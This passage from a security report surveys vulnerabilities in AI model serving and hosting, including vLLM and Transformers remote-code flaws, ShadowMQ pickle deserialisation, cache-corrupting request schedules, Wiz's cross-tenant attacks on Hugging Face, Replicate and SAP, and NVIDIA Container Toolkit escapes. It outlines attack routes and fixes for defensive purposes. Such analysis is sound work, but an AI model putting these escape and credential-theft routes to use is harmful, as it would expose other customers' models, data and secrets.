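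CVE-2026-22807 affected more models because it was in the registry, the part of vLLM that matches each model to the code that runs it. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization*, the registry loaded the code named in every `auto_map` entry when the server started, again without checking the setting. This happened before the server accepted any requests, so access controls on its API could not prevent it. The flaw also affected models in local folders, so an operator who had downloaded a model in advance and cut the server off from the internet could still have run the model's code.

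Both fixes were in place when someone found CVE-2026-27893. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two files that used Transformers to load part of a model. The file for Nemotron VL loaded the component that processes images, and the file for Kimi K2.5 loaded the code that prepares images for the model. Both files hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, regardless of what the operator had chosen. The flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026) lists 15 affected releases.

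The earlier two flaws came from code that never checked the setting. Here Transformers did check it, but vLLM passed `trust_remote_code=True` in two places, whatever the operator had chosen. A review that looked only for missing checks could easily have overlooked these lines, although a text search for that text would have found both. The advisory recommends passing on the operator's choice instead, and stopping with a clear error if the model needs code that the operator has refused.

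According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, the flaw affects servers that use Nemotron or Kimi models. vLLM normally selects the model implementation from the repository's configuration, so an operator who accepts models from strangers could end up using one of these without choosing it. Red Hat advises loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories.

### One flaw with two numbers

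Red Hat's page has a different number because the third flaw almost certainly has two. CVE-2026-4944, published on 28 May 2026, names the same two files and the same fixed value. GitHub had issued the earlier number. The later one came from huntr, a platform where researchers report flaws in AI software, which reserved it on 26 March, the day GitHub published its own, according to Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026). The two records differ in ways that matter to anyone tracking patches:

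| | CVE-2026-27893 | CVE-2026-4944 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.14.1 |
| Fixed version | 0.18.0 | None given |
| Type of flaw | Failure of a protection mechanism | Path traversal |

Path traversal means tricking a program into opening files outside a permitted folder, which is unrelated to this flaw. The version information is a bigger problem because automated scanners compare the packages on a server with the affected versions in such records. A scanner that used only the later record would flag vLLM 0.14.1 but pass 0.17.1, which is also vulnerable. GitHub's entry for the later number, which GCVE's *GHSA-G57C-WGQX-8WX7* (2026) reproduces, has an empty list of affected packages, so a scanner that relied on it would not flag any version.

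A team that has already upgraded to 0.18.0 has the opposite problem: if it tracks flaws by CVE number, it may see a serious flaw still open with no listed fix. Someone has to read both descriptions, notice that the file names match, and close the two entries together. Red Hat opened a separate bug report for each number. The mismatch may last, because the records don't list each other as aliases and NVD had marked its analysis of the later one "Deferred", according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026).

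### The same setting in Transformers and Diffusers

vLLM's operators also depend on Transformers to respect the setting, and it had a flaw of its own. The official record of CVE-2026-4372 is MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026). The company that found the flaw explains the cause in Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Transformers copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own internal settings. One of those settings could name a repository of "kernels", which are specialised routines that make models run faster on GPUs. Transformers then downloaded the kernel package and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

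Version 5.3.0 ignores the two dangerous fields in configuration files. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of fields to a denylist of two.

MITRE's record lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security says the flaw began with 4.56.0, in August 2025. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company identifies the change that introduced the flaw. It counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in about six months, but that figure greatly overstates the danger because exploiting the flaw also required an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period.

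Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security's first report. The release notes mentioned it in one line among other kernel changes, with no severity rating. The CVE record appeared only on 24 May, so for 81 days operators could install the fix but had little reason to think it was urgent. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

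In July 2026, the security company Zafran published related flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Diffusers checked the setting against a configuration file that it downloaded first, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. Code that the check missed could run after the second download. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the Python code.

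That is a better place for it, because every route to the code passes through that step. A check there could have stopped the first two vLLM flaws, but not the third, because vLLM would still have indicated that the operator had agreed. Preventing that mistake requires an override that the calling code can't change, such as the environment variable that forces PyTorch's restricted loader to stay on.

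### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

An operator who refuses all remote code can still run an attacker's code if the serving engine unpickles messages from the network. Large models often run as several processes that exchange data across several machines. Some engines did this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. The connections had no authentication, so anyone who could reach the port could send a pickle that ran commands.

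Oligo Security first found this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Meta fixed it that October by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other engines and traced much of it to copying, as described in *ShadowMQ* (November 2025). A vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular serving engine, began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's Max Server included code borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

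Each project had to make its own fix. vLLM made a newer engine design the default in May 2025. NVIDIA added message authentication to TensorRT-LLM the same month, and Modular replaced pickle in June. When Oligo Security published its report, Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

The same pattern turned up in March 2026 in two more parts of SGLang, one that generates images and other media and one that divides the work of processing inputs between machines. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says both are vulnerable only if the operator has enabled the feature and an attacker can reach its port. Version 0.5.10 fixed them. Dependency scanners are poor at finding copies like these because they identify packages by name and version, which a copied file lacks. Blocking outside access to the engine's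 internal ports protects against every copy, including undiscovered ones.

### Fuzzing the engines

Other flaws need no hostile code. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures that occur when several users' valid requests overlap. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. The paper's tool, GRIEF, varies timed schedules of requests. It changes when requests arrive, cancels some, joins parts of different schedules, and keeps the schedules that cause unusual behaviour.

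A language model can give different answers for harmless reasons, for example when two possible next words are almost equally likely. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule and finds the first point where the answers differ. If the two words at that point were almost equally likely, GRIEF discards the case.

The team ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10 of them, and two have CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13, with eight in vLLM and five in SGLang.

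The most serious group involved the cache where an engine stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. In one test, a model running alone gave the correct answer to a school arithmetic problem, 87. When another client's request disturbed the cache, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent text and with no error message, though the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. In another test, a single client sent one permitted request at a time for 47 minutes, and only 16 requests from the eight other clients received even the first word of an answer.

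These tests used vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, which already had the fixes for all three remote-code flaws. A sandbox around the engine wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker and victim shared the engine inside it. Tenants who need strict separation need separate engines, which usually means paying for more GPUs.

### Fixes and new models in the same releases

An operator who followed the vLLM advisories would have had to upgrade to 0.11.1, then 0.14.0, then 0.18.0. The first and third advisories were less than four months apart. In October 2026, Ferris reported a flaw in vLLM's support for Nemotron VL that lets an attacker without an account exhaust the server's memory (*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, 2026). It affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, including 0.18.0, which fixed the third remote-code flaw.

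Those releases also add support for new models, which is often why operators upgrade. Each new model brings more code, and one line of it can override a setting that works elsewhere, as happened in the Nemotron and Kimi files. Operators who serve only one model still install the support code for all the others.

Upgrades can also break working models. Siddiq and colleagues found frequent complaints about models whose custom code no longer matched the installed version of Transformers. The fix for CVE-2026-4372 made this harder to avoid because users of the 4.57 series had to move to a new major version. Pluto Security lists only 5.3.0 as a fix. Three of the six most downloaded Transformers versions are still vulnerable 4.57 releases. Fear of breaking models may be one reason, along with release notes that drew little attention to the fix.

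Operators can instead pay a vendor to maintain a slower-moving version. Red Hat has released corrected builds for two versions of its inference server, so its customers don't have to follow every vLLM release. But they have to wait for Red Hat's fixes. According to NVD, Red Hat was still adding a fix notice to the record of CVE-2026-27893 in July 2026, more than three months after the flaw became public. During such a wait, the best protection is to load models in an isolated container with no credentials from the host and no outbound network access, as Pluto Security recommends for any model.

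## Hugging Face and Replicate in 2024: containers with too much access around them

Hosting platforms routinely run strangers' model code because customers pay them to. In 2024 Hugging Face let anyone upload a model and try it on the company's machines. Replicate, a smaller hosting service, ran models that customers sent in as complete container images. The cloud security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to both platforms to find out what customers' code could reach from inside its container. On each platform it found a route to other customers' data that did not depend on a flaw in the container software. Wiz published the results in April and May 2024, after working with the two companies on repairs.

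Wiz needed little effort to get its code running. On Hugging Face, it copied GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, and changed the pickle file so that loading the model ran Wiz's code. It then requested a prediction from the model through the Inference API, the service that let visitors try models. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickles and labelled those it considered dangerous, but it still ran those models because so many users relied on pickles. The label could warn anyone about to download the file, but it didn't protect Hugging Face's own servers.

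### The credentials of the machine underneath

Hugging Face ran these models on Kubernetes, which spreads containers over a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each workload runs in a pod of one or more containers. Amazon hosted Hugging Face's cluster.

Amazon's virtual machines can reach a metadata service, an internal address where a machine looks up facts about itself. The service also hands out temporary credentials for whatever role the operator has given the machine, which saves storing passwords on its disk. Unless the operator prevents it, a container on the machine can make the same request and get the same answer. Wiz's model did this and received the node's credentials, which led further:

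```
model code in a container
└── metadata service       hands over the node's cloud credentials
    └── Kubernetes         accepts them as a login for the node
        └── node's rights  include listing pods and reading secrets
            └── secrets    open other parts of the platform
```

A Kubernetes node needs considerable rights because it has to look up which pods to run and fetch the secrets (stored passwords and keys) they use. To log in as a node, Wiz also needed the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, it found the name in a label on one of the company's machines. The node's role could read these labels by default. Wiz then listed the pods in the cluster and read enough secrets to show that an attacker could have reached other customers' models.

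Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default, and had already used the same technique in a public training game. A stronger sandbox might not have helped, since even Google's microVMs leave cluster metadata readable by default.

The newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires a session token, and Wiz recommended limiting how many network hops the reply carrying that token can take. A container is normally one hop further away than the node it runs on, so a limit of one keeps the token from reaching it. Code that escapes to the node, or a container that uses the node's own network, can still obtain the credentials, so the node's role should also have only the permissions it needs.

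### A registry that any build could overwrite

Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications, had better isolation, but only once an application was running. Customers supplied a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building a container image and the program to start afterwards. Wiz first put its code in the start-up program and found the environment quite restrictive. It then moved the code into a build step, which ran in a different environment.

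The build machine was connected to an internal image registry, the server that stores finished images. The registry also held other customers' images, and Hugging Face had not limited each build job to its own, so any build could download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's image and waited for the platform to start it. The attacker's code would then have run inside the victim's container with access to the victim's secrets, and the good isolation around that container would not have prevented this.

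Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries and restricting what each login can do. For a platform with many customers, that means giving each build job a credential that can write only to its own customer's images. Pinning images by hash would add a check that catches replaced images.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit by the time Wiz published its findings on 4 April 2024. It gave no separate dates for fixing the metadata service and the registry. It had also divided up the areas where models run and started using Wiz's products to check its cloud settings. A routine penetration test was still under way to confirm that the fixes worked.

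Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided against it for the time being, and complained that large technology and security companies had left it to pay for most of the protective work. In June 2024 it detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The article does not connect this activity to Wiz's findings. In July 2026 an intruder again got from one worker to the machine it ran on, and then to cloud and cluster credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

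### Replicate's shared network

Replicate had done more than Hugging Face to keep model code away from Kubernetes. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the pod had no Kubernetes account and no special privileges on its node. Wiz could not query the cluster or easily escape the pod, so it looked at the network instead.

Replicate's own account of what Wiz found there comes from nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. Each model ran beside a trusted helper program called director, which gave the model its instructions and was the only one of the two supposed to talk to the rest of the platform. They had separate containers and could not see each other's processes. But both containers were in one pod, and containers in a pod share a network:

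```
one pod on Replicate
├── model container      the customer's code, not trusted
├── director container   Replicate's code, trusted with passwords
└── shared network       carries director's traffic
    └── request queue    holds many customers' requests
```

The shared network exposed director's traffic only because the model's container also had two permissions that let it read and create raw network packets, and because director's connection to the queue was unencrypted. A model could therefore listen to everything that director sent and received.

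The queue ran on Redis, a widely used in-memory data store. Each entry held the customer's input, the name of the model, some details about the customer and an address to notify when there was a result. Redis required a password, which Wiz could not find in its pod. But Director had already logged in, and Wiz was able to insert its own instructions into that open connection. It chose a request from a second account it owned and changed the notification address to a server it controlled. The server received both the prompt and the answer, and Wiz could alter the answer before passing it on. An attacker could have done the same to other customers, including those with private models.

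Replicate had known that this traffic needed encryption but had put the work off because it thought the containers' network isolation gave it more time. Nobody had noticed that the model and director shared a network. Postponing one control because another is in place is reasonable only if someone has tested the existing one.

Wiz reported the problem in January 2024, and Replicate started work on encrypting its internal traffic. Wiz suggested first removing the raw network permissions from model containers. Replicate did this on 2 February, less than 24 hours after the suggestion and just over two weeks after the report. Since 20 February, Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had discovered or used the flaw.

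Network rules between tenants would not have prevented this attack, because Kubernetes applies such rules to whole pods and the two containers shared a pod. The rules can restrict traffic between pods, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, advises operators who lack them to assume that a compromised pod can reach any network resource that any other pod in the cluster can.

### SAP AI Core: one barrier, then a trusted network

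The business software company SAP restricted the network in AI Core, its service for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes how Wiz bypassed that restriction. SAP sent each pod's traffic through a proxy that blocked most of the internal network. It also refused dangerous pod settings, such as running as root, which has full privileges. But it allowed every other user ID, including the proxy's own, which was exempt from the traffic rules. Wiz ran its code under that ID and escaped the network restrictions. An allowlist of user IDs would have refused the request, since no customer had a reason to run as the proxy.

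Beyond the proxy, several internal services required no login, including six file stores with customers' code and training data and the server component of Helm 2, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. Through the Helm server, Wiz obtained the passwords to SAP's image registry and then administrator rights over the cluster. With those rights, Wiz could also read the keys that customers had stored so that AI Core could fetch data from their accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. It confirmed this with the keys from its own account. According to Wiz, requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

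SAP took nearly four months to fix the flaws, which Wiz reported on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first on 16 February, but 12 days later Wiz got around that fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May.

None of these repairs is difficult compared with building a sandbox. Keeping them in place is harder, because ordinary changes to a platform can undo each one:

| Weakness | Matching repair | What could undo it later |
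|---|---|---|
| Containers can reach the metadata service | A hop limit of one | New machines that start with a looser default |
| A node's credentials open too much | A narrow role for each node | A new feature that needs wider rights |
| Builds can overwrite other customers' images | Registry access scoped to each tenant | A second build system with a shared login |
| Model code shares a network with a trusted program | No raw network permissions, and encrypted traffic | A new helper program added to the pod |
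| Internal services trust every caller | Network rules between tenants, and logins on each service | A new internal service that no rule covers |

### Vertex AI and the claim that the problem is general

Wiz argues that AI hosting services in general isolate customers from one another poorly, because they run customers' code and have grown very fast. Wiz sells cloud security, so findings from other researchers are a useful check. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products, has published three studies of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and running models.

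Unit 42's 2024 study, *ModeLeak*, found that Vertex AI gave model code overly broad credentials. Vertex AI runs a customer's training code under a service agent, an account that Google manages. That account could read all of the customer's storage and database tables, although a training job needs only a small part of them. A deployed model had narrower, read-only credentials, but they were enough to copy every other model deployed in the same project, including the extra weights from fine-tuning language models. If a company deployed one malicious model from a public repository, an attacker could have stolen the private models in that project. Google fixed both problems.

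Similar problems turned up in 2026. In January *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a study from the security company XM Cyber, described two parts of Vertex AI where the default settings let users with few rights take over a service agent's role. In March Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that an AI agent on the platform could get credentials from the metadata service and use them to read all the storage in the customer's project. The credentials also gave access to restricted Google images. Google's separate controls prevented anyone from using them to alter the images that other customers run, which had been possible from builds at Hugging Face. Google responded by documenting the accounts more clearly and advising customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has fewer permissions, which leaves much of the repair to them.

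Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, the third study, is the only one whose attack crossed from one customer to another, and it did so before the model reached a container. Google's Python library for Vertex AI stored uploads in a bucket (a named storage area) whose name anyone could predict from the customer's project ID and region. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so an attacker could create it first and swap the uploaded model for a malicious one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google read the file. Unit 42 tested library versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Google made the names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check in version 1.148.0 on 15 April.

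Once the swapped model ran, its credentials let it read models from the victim's other deployments, even though Google had fixed the specific problems from 2024. The model ran under an account with the same name as the one in the 2024 study, *custom-online-prediction*.

The Vertex AI studies support part of Wiz's claim. They show that default credentials with too many rights are a recurring problem, even at Google, which has far more experience of cloud security than Replicate. The evidence that hosting platforms expose one customer's data to another is weaker, since most of what Unit 42 reached belonged to the same customer or to Google.

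These findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Wiz chose its targets because they were prominent, and its *Isolation or Hallucination?* (2024) describes the platforms as attractive to attackers. Researchers also have little reason to publish an attempt that found nothing. Providers don't have to publish the missing data either. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes efforts to improve the disclosure of cloud flaws as fragmented and voluntary.

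The amount of harm is also unclear. Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz told TechTarget that "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", but Wiz wrote in its own reports on Replicate and SAP that no customer data was compromised. Wiz probably could open the data but did not take it. There is some newer evidence of real theft. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers from July to November 2026, and that attackers tried to use secrets sent to at least three of those providers. That points to break-ins at hosting companies, but not necessarily to customers breaking out of their containers.

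### The same queue in 2025

Wiz returned to Replicate with a different method. *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, describes attacks that began with a flaw in NVIDIA's container software and reached the host machine. The researchers reported that every major AI platform they tested was susceptible.

At Replicate, the host's files contained the password to the Redis queue, so Ben-Sasson and Riancho could again access and interfere with prompts and predictions. The February 2024 fixes had closed the route through the shared network, but many customers still shared one queue, and its password was still stored on a machine that ran customers' code. Separate queues, or a password that worked for only one customer's requests, would have limited the damage from both attacks.

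The exposure was worse at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, where the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. With them, the researchers could reach customers' models, source code and secrets. Something similar had happened at Hugging Face, but there the credentials came from the metadata service instead of the host's files.

A month before Black Hat, the same two researchers had compared three providers in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). The same flaw had a minor impact at one, let them move further at another until defenders noticed, and gave them control of the whole service at the third. A third-party summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's talk identifies these as Microsoft's Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean, in that order. The comparison is better evidence than the separate case studies because the flaw was the same each time and the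 results varied with what each provider had left accessible from the host.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers to add virtual machines or a sandbox such as gVisor rather than rely on containers alone. That would make the host harder to reach, but the Redis password and DigitalOcean's cluster credentials would still give the same access to anyone who reached it.

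## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: a flaw in the software that gives containers a GPU

Wiz's 2025 attacks on Replicate and DigitalOcean began with a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. The toolkit does this on the host, with high privileges, before most of the container's limits take effect. Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container image take over the host. It disclosed another serious flaw in July 2026.

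### Why a container needs help

A program uses a GPU through a driver. Part of the driver runs in the host's kernel, and the rest is a set of libraries that the program loads. The two parts have to match, so a container image that included the libraries would work only on machines with the right driver version. Instead, the toolkit adds the host's copies of the libraries when the container starts, along with the device files that programs use to send commands to the GPU.

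With Docker, according to Wiz, a container with a GPU starts roughly like this:

```
docker run
├── NVIDIA's runtime      adds a step to the container's definition
├── runc                  creates the container, without its full limits
├── NVIDIA's hook         runs on the host, adds devices and libraries
├── runc                  applies the security limits
└── container's program   starts
```

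A hook is a program that the container runtime calls at a set point during start-up. NVIDIA's hook handles the container's files from outside the container, with the host's privileges. The container's settings affect what the hook does, including environment variables that determine which driver libraries and GPUs it adds. Mistakes in handling these settings can matter even without an attacker. For example, version 1.18.2 fixed a bug that gave a container every GPU on the machine when its settings specified none, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit.

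The toolkit also uses files from the image. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for computing on GPUs, has a feature called forward compatibility, which lets a program built for a newer version of CUDA run with an older driver. The image includes extra libraries for this, and the toolkit puts them where the program will look for them. All three flaws are linked by NVIDIA's attempts to make this feature safe.

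### An incomplete fix

The flaw from September 2024, CVE-2024-0132, has a severity of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). It is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which the toolkit checked the paths of the compatibility libraries and mounted the files a moment later. A crafted image could change what a path led to in between, so that the toolkit mounted part of the host's file system inside the container. The container could only read the host's files, but Wiz used the host's own container service to gain full control. Wiz had been looking for ways to reach other customers' data through a shared GPU, but dropped that work when it saw how much the toolkit exposed.

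The September fix, version 1.16.2, made the toolkit skip directories and symbolic links (files that point to another path) when it mounted libraries. According to Wiz, NVIDIA's security team found that this patch was incomplete, and Wiz withheld the technical details until a better one was ready. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reached the same conclusion about the patch. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025), a notice from Huawei, explains that an attacker could bypass the new check by using volumes shared between containers and careful timing. It credits Lei Wang with the discovery.

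So CVE-2025-23359 arose from an incomplete fix of the earlier flaw. Yupeng lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3 as affected, which is also more consistent with an old flaw that was never fully fixed than with a new one.

In February 2025, version 1.17.4 stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default, which removed the risky step. MITRE (2025) warns in the official record that this may affect programs that depend on those libraries. An option restores the old behaviour but removes the protection. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* told users of Amazon's ready-made machine images for deep learning to add the libraries to the search path themselves.

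### NVIDIAScape

NVIDIA restored forward compatibility in version 1.17.5 with a new hook. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described how a malicious image could use that hook to run code on the host as root. The design error was letting a privileged host program inherit environment variables from the container image. Such variables can affect which code a program loads, so passing them from an untrusted image to a privileged process is unsafe. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch the hook off.

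Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate previously unknown flaws. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July and rated the flaw's severity 9.0. Wiz estimated that the flaw could affect thousands of organisations but did not explain the estimate. CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July, according to MITRE (2025).

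NVIDIAScape affects versions up to 1.17.7, and 1.17.8 fixes it. Before 1.17.5, it affects only machines that use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard format for describing the devices and files a container needs. Yupeng had recommended CDI mode as an alternative to upgrading because the February flaw did not affect that mode. An operator who took that advice and stayed on 1.17.3 was safe from the February flaw but exposed to NVIDIAScape.

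A bug in version 1.17.7 stopped some containers from working, so NVIDIA recommended in its *Release Notes* that affected users pin the toolkit to 1.17.6, a vulnerable version, until the next patch release. That release, 1.17.8, included the security fix, but its notes list only ordinary repairs. Someone who had pinned 1.17.6 and read only those notes could have decided to delay the upgrade.

The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24260, is another timing error, in which something can change after the software checks it but before the software uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* page rates its severity 8.5 and lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards, so operators have to upgrade.

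| Flaw | Public since | Severity | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, CDI mode only | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

An attacker needs control of the container image to exploit NVIDIAScape. Model code that arrives later, for example in a pickle that the operator's own image loads, would not normally have that control. An allowlist of approved images therefore helps a company that builds its own images much more than it helps a hosting platform whose customers bring theirs. Even when an image has been reviewed, there may be other inputs to check, such as the volumes in Yupeng's notice.

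### What gVisor does with GPU requests

Switching to a stronger sandbox such as gVisor, the usual advice after a container escape, would not have been enough here because the toolkit prepares the container from the host. Wiz confirmed that the September 2024 flaw could mount the host's files into a gVisor sandbox. On some Linux distributions, an attacker would have had to change the last step to full control to make it work in gVisor, so gVisor only made the attack harder.

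gVisor also treats GPU requests differently from ordinary system calls. Programs control a GPU mainly through ioctl, a system call that carries commands specific to one device. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy, which copies each permitted command out of the sandbox and sends it to NVIDIA's driver on the host. nvproxy translates some memory addresses and file references on the way, but it doesn't reimplement the driver. This keeps the slowdown negligible for programs that spend most of their time on the GPU. It also means that a flaw in the driver's handling of a permitted command is still within the sandboxed program's reach.

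gVisor's developers built the allowlist of permitted commands by running many GPU programs and recording which commands they needed. By default it covers computing and basic GPU management, and an operator has to enable graphics or video support separately. Any unlisted command fails, which blocks attacks through rarely used driver features but can also break a legitimate program. gVisor has a tool that shows which missing command caused the failure.

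Only the driver and the hardware separate one program from another on the GPU itself, as *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) pointed out. gVisor's original design for GPU support, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), ruled out adding isolation between GPU workloads. gVisor also doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly.

Driver versions are a continuing maintenance problem. NVIDIA may change the layout of driver commands in any release, so nvproxy must have the exact layout for each version. gVisor supports only selected versions, which follow those available on Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, and drops a version when GKE does. The installed driver must match a supported version exactly. An operator can force gVisor to treat an unsupported driver as a supported one, but gVisor's developers reject bug reports from anyone who does this.

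This can delay security fixes. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) listed 15 flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers and rated them all low in severity. To fix such flaws, an operator using gVisor may have to wait for a gVisor release that supports the new driver, then install both. Changes to the toolkit can also stop containers from starting under gVisor, as one did before version 1.20.1 fixed it.

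Even so, gVisor is worth using for GPU workloads. It keeps model code away from most of the host's kernel, and its developers say it blocks the runc escape from January 2024 even with GPU support turned on. A model's Python packages have the same kinds of flaws as other software, and most of those flaws have nothing to do with the GPU.

### A virtual machine with its own GPU

A host can use GPU passthrough to assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine (VM). The VM runs its own NVIDIA driver and can also run the container toolkit, so a container escape reaches only that VM.

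This would have contained all three toolkit flaws on a platform that gave each customer a separate virtual machine. It would not have helped if several customers' containers had shared a virtual machine, because an attacker could have taken it over and reached the other containers. The software inside the virtual machine also needs patches.

The most obvious drawback is that each virtual machine takes up at least one whole GPU, however little of it the model uses. For platforms that run strangers' code, this may add less expense than it seems, because Google tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on a GPU. A careful operator would therefore need to dedicate GPUs under gVisor as well.

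Passthrough also makes scheduling more complicated. The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's program for installing and managing GPU software on Kubernetes. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator, version 26.7.0 can run containers and virtual machines with GPUs on the same node, using a newer method of assigning devices. That method requires Kubernetes 1.34.2 or later and driver version 580 or later. It has a known problem in which Kubernetes assigns the same GPU to both a container and a virtual machine. Whichever is ready first gets the GPU, and the other fails. NVIDIA advises operators to start such workloads one at a time or keep the two kinds on separate nodes.

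A less demanding measure is to use Kubernetes user namespaces, which make the root user inside a container an ordinary user on the host. But version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator doesn't support them for pods that request GPUs. The toolkit's hook runs as the restricted user and can't read the container's configuration, so the container fails to start. NVIDIA's workaround is to leave user namespaces off for those pods.

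### Patching the host

An operator who runs GPU containers on Kubernetes has to keep at least this software current on each machine or, for the GPU Operator, across the cluster:

| Software | Where updates come from | What can delay or complicate them |
|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit | Linux packages or the GPU Operator | Its packages must have matching versions |
| GPU Operator | NVIDIA, usually through Helm | Upgrades can't skip a major release |
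| GPU driver | NVIDIA's installer or the GPU Operator | Upgrades can interrupt models; gVisor must support the version |
| Linux kernel and runc | The Linux distribution or container vendor | Distributions can be slow; a new kernel usually needs a reboot |

A Python allowlist does not cover the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the GPU driver or the kernel. It lists what Python's installer puts inside the model's environment, whereas the toolkit and driver come from Linux packages or NVIDIA's own images, and the kernel comes with the operating system. An operator could pin and hash every Python package and still start the container with a vulnerable toolkit. Scanners that check only Python packages for known flaws would miss it.

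Operators can also pin host software, but they have to pin all the packages involved. NVIDIA's instructions for staying on version 1.17.6 list four packages, and pinning only two of them could trigger the bug the instructions were meant to avoid. Since version 1.18.0, the toolkit has required its packages to have matching versions.

The GPU Operator automates much of the work but adds software to maintain. Its 26.7.0 release updated 13 components. The Operator can also lag behind toolkit fixes. Version 26.3.1 is vulnerable to CVE-2026-24260, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), and 26.3.2 brought in the fixed toolkit. For NVIDIAScape, MITRE lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, while Wiz also lists 25.3.1. MITRE is probably right, because Wiz's own instructions for installing the fixed toolkit separately are for versions before 25.3.1.

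Updating an old GPU Operator can be slow because NVIDIA's *Platform Support* allows upgrades only within a major release or to the next one. When release 25.3 was current, NVIDIA no longer patched 24.6 or earlier.

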